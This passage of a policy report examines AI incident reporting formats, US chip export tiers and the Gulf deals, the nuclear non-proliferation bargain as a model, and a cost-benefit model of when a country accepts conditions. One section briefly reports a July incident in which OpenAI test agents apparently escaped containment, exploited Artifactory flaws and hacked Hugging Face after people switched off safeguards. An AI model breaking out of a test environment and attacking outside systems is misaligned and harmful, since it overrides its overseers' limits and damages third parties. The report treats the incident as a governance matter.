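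So weak reporting duties within each ecosystem are a larger obstacle than fragmentation for now. Fragmentation would matter more if governments strengthened those duties but kept the reports confidential. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements, and they want the United States and its close allies to exchange reports. Malaysia would need such an arrangement, and China is unlikely to get one while foreign governments suspect that Chinese intelligence services read what China's industry ministry receives.

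### What a shared format can do

The OECD's common reporting format, published in 2025, has 29 fields, seven of which users must fill in. The fields include what happened, who was harmed and what the system was doing. Malaysia and China aren't OECD members, but their hospitals and regulators could use the format without signing anything. The European Commission has said it wants its own approach to align with the OECD's.

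Software security shows that a shared format can work across rival countries. Engineers around the world identify flaws by their CVE numbers, which come from a catalogue that the US government funds. Huawei assigns these numbers to flaws in its own products even though it is on a US trade blacklist. One of the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited has a CVE number, so companies anywhere can check whether they are exposed to it.

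AI incidents have no equivalent in general use. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage and summarises them with AI. It has an entry of 21 July titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), another a week later that adds four more platforms, and a third in August that attributes an attack to a test of OpenAI's Codex. All three appear to describe the same attack, so counting entries would give three incidents instead of one.

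A useful format would also record how people had set up the system. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the July models had "gone rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. California's law requires little more than a date and a short summary, which would leave out both facts. For the Penang hospital, the most useful details would be the model's exact version, the instructions it received and, for a local copy, the fingerprint of its file.

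A reporting format cannot compel developers to report incidents, but governments can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that many governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Malaysia could use its own law to require these reports from companies that supply hosted models. For open-weight models, it could require hospitals to report, and then publish those reports. The hospital in Jakarta could search them for the fingerprint of its model file and find the methotrexate error, even if Washington and Beijing were not exchanging reports.

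## Can access be traded for safety commitments?

A low tier could give a country a reason to negotiate, though critics of tiered access see it as a reason to look elsewhere. If good safety practices earned better access, tiers would encourage those practices in every country that wanted more chips or better models. The Biden administration had something like this in mind with the Diffusion Rule. The White House said that agreements with other governments would cultivate "an international ecosystem of shared values" on AI.

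Officials already had one example in the United Arab Emirates, for which the United States began to require advanced chip licences in 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) recounts that Washington granted some licences only after months of talks, in which G42 gave up its Chinese holdings, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Repeating those talks for every country would have been too slow, so the Diffusion Rule offered a standard procedure.

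### How a company would have earned a larger allowance

Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted 100,000 H100s in Warsaw, twice the cap for the whole of Poland. It could have applied, through a five-step process, to become a "national validated end user". The allowance for that status would have reached about 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025 and kept rising.

1. Poland's government would have made an arrangement with Washington. The Federal Register (2024) published an earlier version of the scheme, which already looked for assurances from the host government about safe and secure use.
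2. The company would have sent BIS details of its ownership, its security plans and its current and potential customers. It would also have agreed to on-site reviews by US officials and explained how it could show that the chips were still in Poland.
3. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would have reviewed the application.
4. If they approved it, BIS would have issued a letter listing what the company could receive and on what conditions.
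5. The company would then have reported its advanced chips every February and August, kept records for five years and had an outside body certify its security annually. BIS could have revoked the status if the company broke the terms or if either government ended the arrangement.

CustomsMobile's copy of the application requirements, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, suggests showing where chips are by measuring how quickly they respond to nearby servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Warsaw within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 80 milliseconds.

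CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* lists the conditions. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The company also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. It had to make sure nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. This last rule would have been hard to enforce, because a cloud company often can't see what customers do with the computers they rent.

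These terms covered only part of what safety norms usually include. They limited some dangerous uses and required companies to report chips that went missing in transit. But they didn't require anyone to test an AI model or report harm it caused. A hospital chatbot running on a validated company's chips could have given patients lethal advice without the company breaking any of these terms.

The rule also had a less direct safety purpose. Validated companies needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the top tier, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set their computing allowances about twelve months behind what such models required. The bureau hoped to use the delay to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the technology spread. No company is publicly known to have gained national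 validated status before the Trump administration abandoned the rule.

### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration negotiated with individual countries instead. In their May 2025 agreement with Washington, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from being diverted. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Particle News' *US drafts tiered AI chip export rules* says the approvals came alongside pledges to invest in American AI.

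The Emirates gained much better terms for importing advanced chips on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive the chips without a licence. Other buyers in the country still need one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing the Emirates' help against Iran, its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States and its controls on sensitive technology. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to Washington's strategy towards Iran. The rule sets no conditions on testing AI models or reporting their failures.

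It does set an unusual condition on ownership. G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define this phrase. The law firm expects the arrangement to be a template for other Gulf states. But few governments elsewhere would want their main AI company to become American or could offer Washington a trillion dollars.

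Little is known about compliance. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, and Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have built systems to meet American demands on security and diversion. BIS calls the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, but in a document that justifies giving it better treatment. Neither government appears to have published audits showing whether the chips have stayed where they should, and even less is public about Humain's compliance.

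Some evidence suggests that safety norms reached Abu Dhabi along with American technology. G42 signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024, a month after Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company, and later published a framework for managing frontier risks. But no published chip deal required either step. Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada also took both steps, even though their countries' favourable access to American chips did not depend on them.

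### Carnegie's case for revised tiers

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued for keeping tiers but making them simpler and fairer. It warned that individual deals would overwhelm the government. Four departments can object to a licence or add conditions, and without a general policy to guide them, they might unintentionally approve almost nothing. Negotiators might also give away valuable technology for minor trade concessions.

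Carnegie also predicted that controls on known smuggling routes would push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added Brazil to the licence list, citing the risk of diversion.

The article proposed several changes:

- Move the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland into the top tier.
- Give India a larger allowance.
- Let trusted cloud companies decide how to divide their chips among middle-tier countries, within an overall limit.
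- Cut the annual licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s per company to about 300, because a buyer could set up shell companies to collect several allowances.
- Tell middle-tier countries that they can earn promotion.

The last change matters most for spreading norms, since a country has less reason to improve its practices if it can't move up. However, Carnegie suggested leaving the exact requirements open to preserve Washington's bargaining power, so a government that wanted promotion would have to guess what to change. Its examples of what to ask for were also mostly geopolitical. It wanted the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, and India to lower trade barriers and buy less Russian oil. Even these defenders of tiers did not make model testing a central demand.

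Under the replacement rule that it drafted and dropped in early 2026, the administration would have asked the largest buyers to invest in the United States, which the Diffusion Rule never required, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes. According to Morgan Lewis, Kessler told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule.

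### The nuclear bargain

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they can get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

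The UAE made a stricter version of this bargain in 2009. In an agreement with the United States, it gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, then bought four reactors from South Korea whose design relied on American technology. The agreement lets the UAE ask for better terms if the United States offers them to another Middle Eastern country, so the UAE had less reason to fear that a neighbour would get the same technology for a smaller concession. The 2026 chip rule has no comparable clause.

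Several features helped the nuclear bargain work. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The inspectors work for the IAEA, an international agency, so a buyer doesn't have to admit officials from the country that sold it the reactor. After India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, agreed on common conditions. This made it harder for buyers to get easier terms by switching sides in the Cold War. Each country that joined also benefited from its neighbours' promises not to build weapons.

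The Non-Proliferation Treaty hasn't always worked. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, so offering that help as a reward can increase the danger. American alliances and the threat of sanctions probably also explain part of the restraint countries have shown.

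| | Nuclear treaty | Validated status | Emirates rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Civilian nuclear technology | More chips | Chips without a licence |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips | Chips |
| Who checks | IAEA | US officials and outside auditors | US officials |
| Do rival suppliers ask for the same? | Largely | No | No |

AI chips are the easiest part of AI to fit into such a bargain, because they are physical objects that an inspector can count and locate. Safe behaviour is much harder to inspect. AI has no agreed threshold like the eight kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards, and a model that passes a test may behave differently after someone alters it or connects it to new tools. AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA, since the international testing network publishes guidance but doesn't inspect anyone.

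### When should a country accept?

A simple model helps to show how much Washington could ask for. Let B be the value of American access over five years, q the chance that Washington cuts the country off anyway, A the value of the best alternative and C the cost of complying. If a cut-off destroyed the whole benefit, the country should accept when

(1 − q) × B > A + C

Suppose access is worth $10 billion, the alternative is worth $6 billion, compliance costs $1.5 billion, and the government sees a 10% chance of a cut-off. These figures are invented.

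| Situation | Discounted value of access | Alternative plus compliance | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $9 billion | $7.5 billion | Yes |
| An unannounced cut-off elsewhere raises q to 30% | $7 billion | $7.5 billion | No |
| A better open-weight model raises A to $8 billion | $9 billion | $9.5 billion | No |
| Both | $7 billion | $9.5 billion | No |

At the starting values, the country would refuse once it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 25%. Washington could win it back by asking for less, but promising notice before any restriction might be a smaller concession. The model's estimate of the damage is too high for a short interruption like that of June 2026, though a government can't know how long an interruption will last when it begins.

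A country that can fall back on its alternative loses much less from a cut-off. If it could still get the alternative's full value, it should accept when

(1 − q) × (B − A) > C

The left side is then $3.6 billion at the starting point, $2.8 billion after the cut-off alone and $1.8 billion after the better model alone. All three exceed the $1.5 billion cost of complying. The country refuses only if both changes happen, which lowers the left side to $1.4 billion. Hedging therefore makes a country more willing to accept American conditions. Validated status worked against this because it ruled out advanced Chinese chips as a backup.

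The effect of a better open-weight model also depends on whether the deal offers chips or model access. The new model competes directly with a closed American model, but it needs chips to run, so it can make American chips more valuable. If it added $2 billion to the value of both American chips and the alternative, the comparison in the first formula would be $10.8 billion against $9.5 billion, and the country would accept the deal. A country can therefore still accept a chip deal after an advance in Chinese models that would make it reject a similar deal for access to Claude.

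Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives reasons to expect both A and q to rise. Developers can increasingly improve AI through better algorithms instead of more computing power, which makes lacking the best chips less of a disadvantage. Washington's changes of policy also give middle powers a reason to diversify. The November 2026 rule may have strengthened that reason, because it includes assertions that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" about the legal status of arrangements data centre operators had already made with Chinese customers.

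### Resentment, rivals and voluntary promises

Accepting conditions can hurt a government politically if its voters see them as an insult. The Diffusion Rule put 19 of NATO's 32 members in its middle tier, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that other nations might see its terms as a coercive imposition of American values. Fudan University, in China, describes a system in which a country's ability to build critical digital infrastructure may depend on White House approval. But unequal terms don't always prevent agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty openly divides its members into two classes, and almost every country joined it, though India, Pakistan and Israel did not. The favoured countries in that treaty also made a promise, whereas the United States did not promise under the Diffusion Rule that a company which met every condition would keep its supply.

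A rival supplier that asks for less could undercut the arrangement, as China did when it sold armed drones with few conditions. Carnegie Endowment reports that in January 2025 American officials saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips while its own demand remained unmet. Huawei's continuing chip shortage has supported their view so far, but American leverage will weaken if Huawei's production grows. Washington has much less leverage over models, since a country can already download a Chinese one without accepting inspections.

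Some commitments also spread without any reward. Kenya and Singapore joined the international testing network in November 2024, two months before the Diffusion Rule put both in its middle tier, and membership brought them no chips. Chinese companies made safety pledges the following month, although no American supplier offered them anything in return. These commitments were fairly easy to make, which may be why no reward was needed. Access to chips would be better traded for obligations that governments rarely volunteer for, such as letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.
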